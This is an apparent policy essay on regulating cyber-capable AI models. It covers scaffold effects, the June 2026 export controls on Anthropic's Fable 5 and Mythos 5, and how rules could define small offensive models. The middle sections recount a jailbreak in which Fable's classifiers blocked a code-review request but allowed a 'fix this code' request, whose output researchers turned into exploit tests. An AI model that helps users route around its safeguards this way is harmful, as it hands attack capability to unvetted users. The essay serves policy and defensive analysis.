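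The scaffold can matter more than either size or compute. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested how well models find a type of flaw that lets one user open another user's records, using 144 real examples that reviewers had confirmed in four codebases. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many with the best of three scaffolds as with the worst. One of the scaffolds was Semgrep's own product, so the company had a reason to welcome this result.

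In the same test, the open GLM-5.2 found about 23 of the 144 flaws and Mythos found 20, with a slightly larger share of false alarms. This is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 was the better model, because Mythos ran inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored its answers by a different method.

To test how well models check suspected flaws, AISLE gave more than 25 of them a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b and R1 correctly classified it as safe, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most versions of GPT-5.4 got it wrong. One simple exercise can't establish that small models are better at checking, and GPT-OSS-20b failed to recognise the FreeBSD repair until AISLE added a scaffold. Trying to exploit a suspected flaw is a more dependable way to check it. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raised relatively few false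 alarms, so a model's skill at writing exploits can also make it better at checking.

There is very little evidence on whether small models can fix flaws. GPT-OSS-120b proposed essentially the same fix for the OpenBSD flaw that OpenBSD adopted. But a usable fix also has to leave the rest of the program working and satisfy its maintainers, and AISLE didn't test the small models on that. AISLE's own system has produced fixes that maintainers accepted, but it uses a range of models.

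Training compute is most informative about exploits for well-defended software, where only leading models had succeeded by the summer of 2026. Even there, a compute threshold would have been a poor guide, and a regulator would have had to test the models to tell them apart. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were almost certainly both above 10²⁵ operations, but GPT-5.5 succeeded on one V8 flaw and Mythos Preview on 18.

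The choice of training material also matters, but its effects are hard to predict. Z.ai's practice tasks helped bring GLM-5.3 close to the leading closed models at exploitation, but the model found fewer of the flaws in Semgrep's August test than GLM-5.2 had. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data from the model's training before releasing its weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks, probably because general skill at programming and planning made up for much of the missing data. This supports watching large models, but doing so would not catch narrow specialists like Dante-7B.

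## June 2026: Export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April because of its hacking ability. On 9 June 2026 the company released a new model of the same class in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it.

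Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that these safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests resembling dangerous security work. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them on a minor task would still be far from being able to do anything dangerous. The US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations helped test the safeguards before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of tasks. The company expected people to find narrower jailbreaks and suspected that no developer could prevent them all.

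### From the Amazon report to the lifting of controls

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, told the Trump administration that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof", a White House official said in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*.

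The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had not heard of such a threat before.

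A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including deemed exports. This covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's older models stayed online.

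Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time. Anthropic said the first recipients were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline.

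On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

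### Treating access as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company, privately and without a public rulemaking, that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS was already using such letters regularly. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) mentions some that BIS sent to the chip company Nvidia about sales to China.

The letter to Anthropic cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. BIS's regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

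Lawyers still called the order unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) observes that Commerce had never before controlled an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, or treated use of a model over the internet as an export. Commerce had also never used a provision about military intelligence in a few countries to require licences for every foreign person in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* also found the order's breadth new, though not the type of letter.

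The government's case was weakest on remote use. Someone who uses Fable types a request and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

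Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence of the order. A foreign laboratory could send Fable a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, so access might eventually give away the technology. The essay argues that showing object code to a foreign national is not a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make it an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to Fable one. This comparison applies only to people inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For users abroad, the stronger argument is that the model never leaves Anthropic's servers.

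The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software. That seems doubtful, because the exclusion is for software that people can pass on without restriction. Millions of people could use Fable, but they couldn't copy it or share it.

Rozenshtein also raises the theory that the controlled item is the model's answer. BIS's regulations cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and an answer that explains how to build an exploit might qualify under the intrusion-software entries. This theory would connect the order directly to the 2013 text but would justify a much narrower control. Most of Fable's answers had nothing to do with hacking, and BIS's exception for cybersecurity exports lets Americans send this kind of know-how to private recipients in most countries without a licence. Lutnick's letter also named the models, not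 particular outputs.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the immediate need for a court ruling.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, who co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public account of the government's side. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he said that officials had warned Anthropic and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He also said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official accusing the company of "recklessness"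 and cites several sources who said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

Sources close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. The company also said it had explicit government approval to release Fable, although one of these sources told Axios only that the company had notified officials several times and that they had not objected. Much of this dispute rests on anonymous accounts of phone calls and can't be settled from the public record. Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. The Defense Department had labelled it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the company was challenging that decision in court. Some observers therefore suspected that the order was meant as punishment.

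The technical evidence is better, though most of it comes from Anthropic. On 12 June the company said the demonstration had revealed a few minor flaws that were already publicly known. Its later account added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws. Every model it tried could produce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

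This is good evidence that Amazon's results did not require a model as capable as Fable, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because a model given code with simple flaws can find only simple flaws. Officials could reasonably ask what the same request would produce with harder code, since Mythos Preview had been much better than other models at writing exploits. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability specific to Mythos, but Amazon's paper is not public, so outsiders can't tell how far its researchers pushed the technique.

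An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos's standard. That explains why the government worried about Fable's underlying model, but not why this demonstration warranted a shutdown. Some reports also linked the order to fears that a Chinese group was gaining access. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that these reports rely on anonymous sources, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the concern with the company.

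Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, Amazon's technique would score low on added capability. It would score high on ease of discovery, since many people might think of asking a model to fix code. The main dispute was over how many kinds of attack it helped with.

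### The open letter and the undisclosed paper

On Sunday 14 June, security specialists asked the government to lift the controls. They addressed their open letter, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the effort. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The number soon passed 100, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

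The signatories accepted that models like Mythos can find flaws and write working exploits. They objected that other models could do so too, as iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* explains, and that removing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would hurt defenders more than attackers. Their letter shows how much working defenders valued the models, but it doesn't help much in judging the jailbreak, because the signatories, with one known exception, had not read Amazon's paper.

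Katie Moussouris, who had advised the American delegation when it renegotiated the intrusion-software controls, was the exception. Anthropic had given her the paper privately and asked for her assessment. She appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it, she writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Her account is therefore the most informative one from outside the company and the government, but Anthropic chose her to review the paper.

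Moussouris describes an experiment in which researchers asked several models to review code for security problems. They used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code, but fixed it when the researchers then asked it to. In several further steps, partly by hand, they turned its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

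She considered this ordinary defensive work. A defender needs a model that can correct a file, explain why the correction matters and write a test for it. She joked about printing "fix this code" on a T-shirt with a notice that the shirt was a munition, in the style of the 1990s protests against encryption controls.

Moussouris's description leaves out that a script that tests a security repair may work by attempting the attack, just as the researcher in Chicago checks the router's patch by running the exploit again. The code she calls a test and the code Anthropic calls a demonstration of an exploit may well be the same. A request to fix code can also reveal a flaw without any script, because the correction shows where the code was wrong. Fable's classifiers had blocked the request to review the code but allowed another that could reveal much of the same information.

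Moussouris argued that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, and that trying to would only make the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, but the company admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

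### How far the parallel with 2013 holds

Moussouris compared the order with the 2013 intrusion-software controls, which accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response until she and others won exemptions in 2017. She argued that restricting Fable and Mythos would again harm defence while doing "nothing to impede attackers".

The comparison is sound on the harm to defenders. The order had no exemption for defensive work, so an engineer in Canada would have counted as a foreign national even when using Fable to repair a router. When Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, he allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 instead of exempting particular purposes, so an equally careful company that wasn't on the list still could not use it. The 2017 exemptions, by contrast, apply to anyone responsible for fixing a flaw or handling an incident.

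The harm had a different cause, however, because Lutnick named two products, whereas the Wassenaar drafters described a function. The researcher in Chicago therefore had no reason to ask a lawyer whether the order covered the router exploit. Mayer Brown warned that BIS could extend the same reasoning to other cloud services that find vulnerabilities, but their providers could carry on as before until it did. Anthropic's classifiers are in some ways closer to the 2013 text than the order is, because they also have to separate attack from defence by looking at the content of a request, and also catch defensive work.

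Naming a hosted product also makes a control much easier to enforce. Fable was offline less than five hours after the letter arrived, whereas German prosecutors searched FinFisher's offices years after the sale they were investigating. The order was easy to reverse, too. Lutnick withdrew it after 18 days, while revising the 2013 text took four years and the consent of every Wassenaar member. But Anthropic's customers had no chance to comment before the order took effect, as the public did with the 2015 draft rule, and Lutnick could issue a similar letter at any time.

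Moussouris's claim about attackers is too strong, since anyone hoping to misuse Fable lost access along with everybody else. But they could still use open models and those of other American companies, which the order did not affect, and Anthropic's tests suggest that several of these could have done what Amazon's researchers did. Moussouris also predicted that many foreign and open-weight systems would match Fable and Mythos within months. In November, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. At best, then, a longer shutdown would have denied attackers these abilities for a few months.

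A similar letter would achieve nothing against Dante-7B, because developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, as Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). But a company that offered a small hacking model only through its own servers could switch it off as quickly as Anthropic did Fable, however much compute was used to train it.

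### The executive order and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains that the order tells national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and to design a process through which developers can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides. A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to trusted partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work together on software flaws and fixes.

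The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order still creates the main thing a mandatory system would need, a government test of when a model has become dangerous. Just Security thought the administration could not lawfully impose such a system without authority from an existing or new statute. In the letter to Anthropic, Lutnick relied on export law for that authority, before the voluntary process was ready.

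OpenAI's next release suggests that the letter affected other companies. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, it released the model only to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, concludes that the process is voluntary in name only. The evidence of pressure is indirect, since OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. But any developer that had just seen Anthropic lose its newest product had a strong reason to agree to the government's request.

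Some critics of the June order wanted the government to have additional formal powers. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, called for a standard way to evaluate models and for remedies proportionate to the problem. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

The administration finished its framework in early August and briefed a few large companies on it, but did not publish it. According to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only participating companies would learn the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers feared rules shaped by their largest competitors. The text was still secret in October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions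 About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...* (2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

The benchmark matters for small models because it measures what a model can do rather than how much computation was used to train it. In principle, a small model that was exceptionally good at hacking could reach the required score. It is impossible to tell whether one could qualify in practice while the threshold is classified, and the word "frontier" suggests that officials had larger models in mind. A review also starts only when a developer asks for one, and the maker of a narrow hacking model may have little reason to ask. If that developer publishes the weights, the framework offers no way to restrict them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework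 means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit closed models for review, and that nothing in the text should be read as restricting open models after release.

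## How a rule could define a small cyber model

Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic named two products. A standing rule for small cyber models would have to describe them instead, because a developer can train a new one in a few days. The rule could set a limit on training compute, look at what the developer designed the model to do, or measure what the model can do. Four examples show how much the choice matters:

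- Dante-7B, Outflank's model for writing programs that evade Microsoft Defender
- GPT-OSS-20b, OpenAI's small general model, running inside AISLE's nano-analyzer scaffold to scan code for flaws
- VulnLLM-R, the seven-billion-parameter model that Nie and colleagues trained to detect vulnerable code for defenders
- Fable 5, Anthropic's large general model, which customers use through Anthropic's servers

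A useful definition would cover Dante and the model behind Fable 5, since both can write attack code. It would put as little burden as possible on the two systems that only look for flaws.

### Lowering the compute threshold

The present thresholds cover only Fable 5, which is almost certainly above the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations and probably above the American one of 10²⁶. Dante took about 10²⁴ operations, including the training of its base model. The estimates for GPT-OSS-20b and VulnLLM-R's base model are both just under 8 × 10²³.

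A threshold of 5 × 10²³ would cover all four, but also many ordinary small chatbots. Moving the threshold can't solve this, because Dante is an ordinary programming model with less than 0.1% extra training. A threshold just high enough to exclude the base model would cover any slightly fine-tuned version of it, whatever the purpose.

A regulator could instead count only the operations used in fine-tuning. A threshold of 7 × 10¹⁹ operations would cover both Dante and PrivEsc-LLM, the small model for taking over Linux machines. But a hospital would cross the same threshold by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on 1.7 billion tokens of medical text, which would cost little more than $100 in computing.

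The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took a better approach. Its control on foreign-made weights extended to any version that someone had further trained or modified, for example by fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). A hacking model fine-tuned from a controlled model would have remained controlled, however little compute the fine-tuning used. The rule would not have covered Dante, because its base model was far below the threshold and already public.

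BIS formally removed most of that rule on 19 November 2026, including 4E091, the control-list entry for model weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The new controls in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) apply to chips and data centres. One of them requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

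BIS sets that amount at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 16,000 units. The limit therefore equals roughly 750 H100s, while Outflank used eight to train Dante.

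### Does the current entry cover Dante?

Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software. If an American company had built Dante and wanted to sell the weights privately to a penetration-testing firm in Japan, it would first have to decide whether the loaders Dante writes are intrusion software.

Dante's loaders meet the first condition of the definition because they are designed to avoid detection by a monitoring tool. They may not all meet the second. A loader that inserts the tester's remote-control software into another running program meets it, because it changes what that program executes. A loader that starts the software as a separate process might not, because running that software is the loader's normal job.

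The company would gain little from this argument. The remote-control software is probably intrusion software itself, because testers need it to go unnoticed and use it to take data. A loader that didn't meet the definition would then be a program for delivering intrusion software, so 4D004 would cover the loader. Dante would instead fall under another entry in the American rule in the Federal Register, 4D001.a, which covers software specially designed to develop or produce 4D004 items.

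Most of Dante's loaders fail to evade Defender, but that doesn't exempt it, because the definition depends on what software is designed to do, not on whether it succeeds. BIS also applies the entry beyond spyware, to commercial tools specially designed to deliver the exploits that remove a phone's restrictions.

Model weights are less clearly software. A weights file is a long list of numbers that another program has to load and run, so an exporter could argue that it is technology instead. The Wassenaar Arrangement defines technology as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. Its examples include formulae, tables and "models", and SIPRI thinks the term could conceivably extend to trained AI models. BIS treated weights as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay on Fable, this is the likelier reading.

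If Dante's weights are technology, the relevant entry is 4E001.c, which covers technology for developing intrusion software. The usual test is whether a controlled item requires the information to reach its controlled performance. That test is hard to apply here because intrusion software is not itself a controlled item. In the American text, 4E001.a refers to the general note that contains the test but 4E001.c does not, so it is unclear whether the test applies to 4E001.c.

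Whether the weights are classified as technology or software affects which export rules apply. If they are technology, giving them to a foreign colleague in Chicago can be a deemed export, but the exclusion for vulnerability disclosure is available. If they are software in a form that only machines read, the same transfer isn't a deemed export, but the exclusion doesn't apply and the seller has to rely on the ACE licence exception.

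The existing entries would probably cover Dante if its owner had kept it private. BIS leaves many commercial testing tools under the older encryption entry, but the owner couldn't use that entry because Dante's weights don't encrypt anything. ACE would still normally allow the sale to Japan without a licence. The real Dante is outside the American regulations because Outflank published it.

### Why "specially designed" suits a specialist

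Under BIS's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*, an item is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the function the entry describes. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* confirm that this test applies to software that an entry defines by its function. The law firm Steptoe quotes further guidance that the properties must have a "direct and proximate causal relationship" to the function, and criticises the language as highly vague.

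The test is easy to apply to Dante, even if it is vague. Outflank's training gave the model its ability to evade Defender and had no other purpose. The entry also covers "modified" software, so it doesn't matter that Alibaba trained the base model.

GPT-OSS-20b has no comparable property, because it may use the same parameters to explain a contract, write a spreadsheet formula and spot a memory error. If general programming skill were enough to bring a model under control, the control entry would cover every capable coding model. SIPRI warns that export controls can't include all widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

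Nano-analyzer, the scaffold around GPT-OSS-20b, does have a special purpose, but it only looks for flaws. BIS doesn't control information about the discovery of a vulnerability, and finding one isn't the same as generating, controlling or delivering intrusion software. If somebody rebuilt the scaffold to write exploits and try them on the Japanese router until one got past the router's protections, the entry could cover the scaffold. It could still leave the model, which supplies most of the capability, uncontrolled, and anyone with the model could write another scaffold.

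VulnLLM-R is outside the entry for the same reason as nano-analyzer. This is the right result for a defender's tool, but the entry would also exclude an identical model that a criminal group trained to choose its targets.

Large general models are harder to classify. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for many tasks and also had it practise finding vulnerabilities. An official could attribute the model's ability to write exploits mainly to that practice or mainly to its general programming skill. A rule based on the developer's purpose would not cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is good at simulated attacks even though Moonshot removed hacking data from its training.

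Fable 5 is probably outside 4D004 too, although some of its answers might be controlled technology. Just Security argues that the existing rules suit single transfers of fixed information between known parties, not a system that produces unlimited answers for users who may be anonymous.

Officials would also have to prove the developer's purpose. Training data can help them do this, and SIPRI notes that many arms manufacturers prepare their own, which makes classification easier. Outflank's training of its model against Defender is strong evidence of purpose. But Outflank didn't release the training code, so an official with only the weights would have to demand the company's records or infer the purpose from what the model does.

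SIPRI recommends that governments explain when a model meets the existing tests, and that they consider new entries with technical parameters for sensitive uses such as facial recognition. Its focus is mainly weapons and surveillance, but the same approach would work for cyber models. An entry could cover weights whose developer chose training examples or rewards specifically to produce code that evades monitoring or defeats protections. Such an entry would settle whether weights are software or technology. Its drafters would still have to write it more narrowly than the 2013 definition of intrusion software, which also described ordinary defensive techniques.

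The burden of such an entry might be small. When BIS adopted the intrusion-software entries in 2021, it estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year would qualify for ACE and only 50 would need a licence application. BIS derived these rough figures from the total value of American computing and telecommunications service exports, and they don't include the work of checking whether a licence is needed.

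### Gupta and Reddie's capability test

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American policy rests on a mistaken belief that the danger from AI grows with the compute used to train large language models. Gupta and Reddie trace this belief partly to research showing that larger training runs predictably improved general performance. In 2020 the policy analyst Ben Buchanan added that compute gave the United States a more lasting advantage than data or algorithms, because advanced chips come from few places and governments can restrict their export. Gupta and Reddie accept that compute is a bottleneck for the most advanced research, but they object that officials then began to use it to measure how dangerous a model was.

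They see two drawbacks. The first is that adversaries can build dangerous systems for specific tasks without much compute. Ukraine's military runs models with only millions of parameters on small Nvidia computers about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200 data-centre chip. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is designed for training models to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

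The other drawback is political. Governments never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, so they could relax a threshold without showing that the harm had become less likely. When the Commerce Department announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

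The military examples are good evidence that small models can matter in war, but they involve recognising objects, not hacking. Dante and PrivEsc-LLM better support the argument about cyber models. The political claim is harder to accept in full, because the dispute over Fable 5 was about what a model could do and still turned into an argument about motives and private phone calls. Gupta and Reddie concede that their approach would only change what people have to argue about, not end political conflict.

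One proposed definition of "AI weaponization" does not depend on compute. A system qualifies if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or to gain a decisive advantage in a conflict. It also qualifies if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so, whatever its developer intended. Materially helping to bring about these effects is enough. A model that would need substantial retraining to gain that capability doesn't count, so a crop-monitoring model is not a weapon merely because someone could retrain it to find military targets.

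Under the proposal, evaluators would apply the definition by testing models continuously. Each test would specify its data, measure of success, conditions and hardware. A hacking test might require a model, in an isolated environment, to write working exploits for the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of deliberately flawed programs. Evaluators would record how often the model succeeded and how long it took, both with and without access to the source code.

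The tests would cover hardware and data as well as finished models. Chipmakers would have to provide new hardware for testing before they could export it, and owners of large proprietary datasets would supply a sample. Outside researchers would then build the best systems they could from these resources. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, would design the tests and run them on a secure part of the National AI Research Resource, a government programme that provides computing to researchers. If a dangerous task became possible on cheaper chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds immediately.

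Gupta and Reddie would keep compute thresholds as "downstream instruments" that officials adjust to the test results. This could work for a capability that still requires a large cluster. It helps little with Dante, because a hardware limit strict enough to prevent Dante's training would stop much ordinary work, as Puri's comparison of workloads also suggests.

### Testing the defender's model

VulnLLM-R fits Gupta and Reddie's definition well. They give the autonomous discovery of software vulnerabilities as an example of materially helping with harm, and Nie and colleagues' system found 15 that were previously unknown. Nie and colleagues' defensive intentions don't exclude the model, because capability alone is enough to meet the definition. The limit on retraining doesn't exclude it either, since an attacker could use the model as it is. A high score at finding flaws shows that a model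 is good at work that attackers and defenders both do, so the best defensive tools would be among the first that the rule covered.

A regulator could test models only on exploitation and evasion. VulnLLM-R would then score zero, because it labels code and doesn't attack it, while the model behind Fable 5 would score highly. This test is better but imperfect, since defenders also write exploits to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

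A general test of hacking could easily miss Dante, which only writes loaders. It would almost certainly fail every task in ExploitBench, which asks for exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine. Evaluators would find its ability only if they had thought to include a task on writing loaders that evade Microsoft Defender. Other specialized models pose the same problem, because they may be excellent at one task and useless at the rest.

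The exception for models that need substantial retraining is also hard to apply. Turning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B into Dante took very little computing but months of an expert's time. If evaluators measured retraining only by the computing it took, they would have to treat Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as a weapon too, along with many other programming models.

Results also depend on how many attempts or rounds of commands evaluators allow. Dante succeeds in about 8 percent of single attempts. If the pass mark were 25 percent and attempts were independent, Dante would fail with three attempts per request and pass with four. In Normann and colleagues' tests, a 70 percent pass mark would cover PrivEsc-LLM but not Claude Opus 4.7 if each had five rounds of commands, and would cover both if each had 20.

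The scaffold can change a result just as much, as it did when GPT-OSS-20b checked the repaired FreeBSD code. Someone can also build a better scaffold after a model passes its safety test, so a regulator would have to repeat the test. For Fable 5, the regulator would have to decide whether to test the product with its safeguards or the model without them.

Someone then has to test the models. Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open models from one leaderboard alone. The computing for a narrow test can be cheap. Normann and colleagues' 120 attempts with PrivEsc-LLM cost about a fifth of a cent per success, or roughly 22 cents altogether. At that price, the computing to run the same test on 5,000 small models would cost about $1,100.

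Skilled labour would cost far more. If an expert spent one day on each of 5,000 public models, finding the instructions and tools that brought out its best performance, the work would take about 20 years. That estimate leaves out private models, which developers don't submit to leaderboards, and new fine-tuned versions, which anyone can produce within days. Government institutes such as CAISI and Britain's AISI have so far published detailed tests of individual leading models, which is a much smaller job.

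### The definitions compared

The table shows which of the four examples each definition would cover. The entry for intrusion software assumes that the owner keeps the model private.

| Definition | Dante-7B | GPT-OSS-20b in a scanner | VulnLLM-R | Fable 5 | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ | No | No | No | Almost certainly above 10²⁵, probably above 10²⁶ | A few large developers |
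| Training compute above 5 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Developers of ordinary small models |
| Specially designed to generate, control or deliver intrusion software | Probably | No | No | Probably not | Makers of offensive testing tools |
| High score at finding flaws | No | Yes, with a good scaffold | Yes | Yes | Defenders |
| High score at exploitation or evasion | Only if the test includes its task | Unlikely | No | Yes, without its safeguards | Makers of testing tools, and the evaluators |

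### Keeping compute thresholds and adding a cyber rule

Using both a high compute threshold and a purpose test makes sense because the threshold covers Fable 5, the purpose test covers Dante, and neither affects the two scanning systems. Any single definition that covers both Dante and Fable 5 would either burden ordinary developers and defenders or require a test for every narrow attack.

Compute thresholds are also worth keeping for dangers unrelated to hacking, such as a large general model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Regulators can use a high threshold to identify the few developers they need to question. If they lowered it enough to cover Dante, it would also cover a huge number of harmless models and would no longer narrow their search.

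A separate cyber rule could start with a model's purpose, regardless of its size. It would apply to anyone who trained or modified a model specifically to exploit flaws, defeat protections or evade monitoring, but not to those who trained one only to find or classify flaws. Developers covered by the rule would have to test the model on the task it was built for, and would face further duties only if it outperformed freely available models. The AI Diffusion Rule similarly exempted private weights that were less powerful than the best open ones.

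This order would make testing much more manageable, because evaluators could ignore the thousands of models that nobody had trained for an attack. A suitable test would often exist already, because a developer who uses reinforcement learning has built one. A regulator could ask for that test and repeat it with more attempts or a different scaffold.

People who disagree about compute thresholds could accept separate rules for small cyber models and large models. Heim and Koessler expect other laws to deal with some dangerous low-compute models, and Gupta and Reddie would keep thresholds for enforcement. Separate rules would also be easier to correct. If the cyber definition turned out to cover defensive work, legislators could change it without reopening the law on large models.

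The main objection to a rule for specialized models is that it might achieve little, because general models catch up. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight general model, already beats PrivEsc-LLM at taking over Linux machines when both have 20 rounds. Restricting PrivEsc-LLM would deny an attacker only a cheaper way to do the same thing. The rule would be most valuable for tasks that large developers neglect or deliberately block, as they did with Dante's task in 2025, and perhaps only for a year or two in each case.

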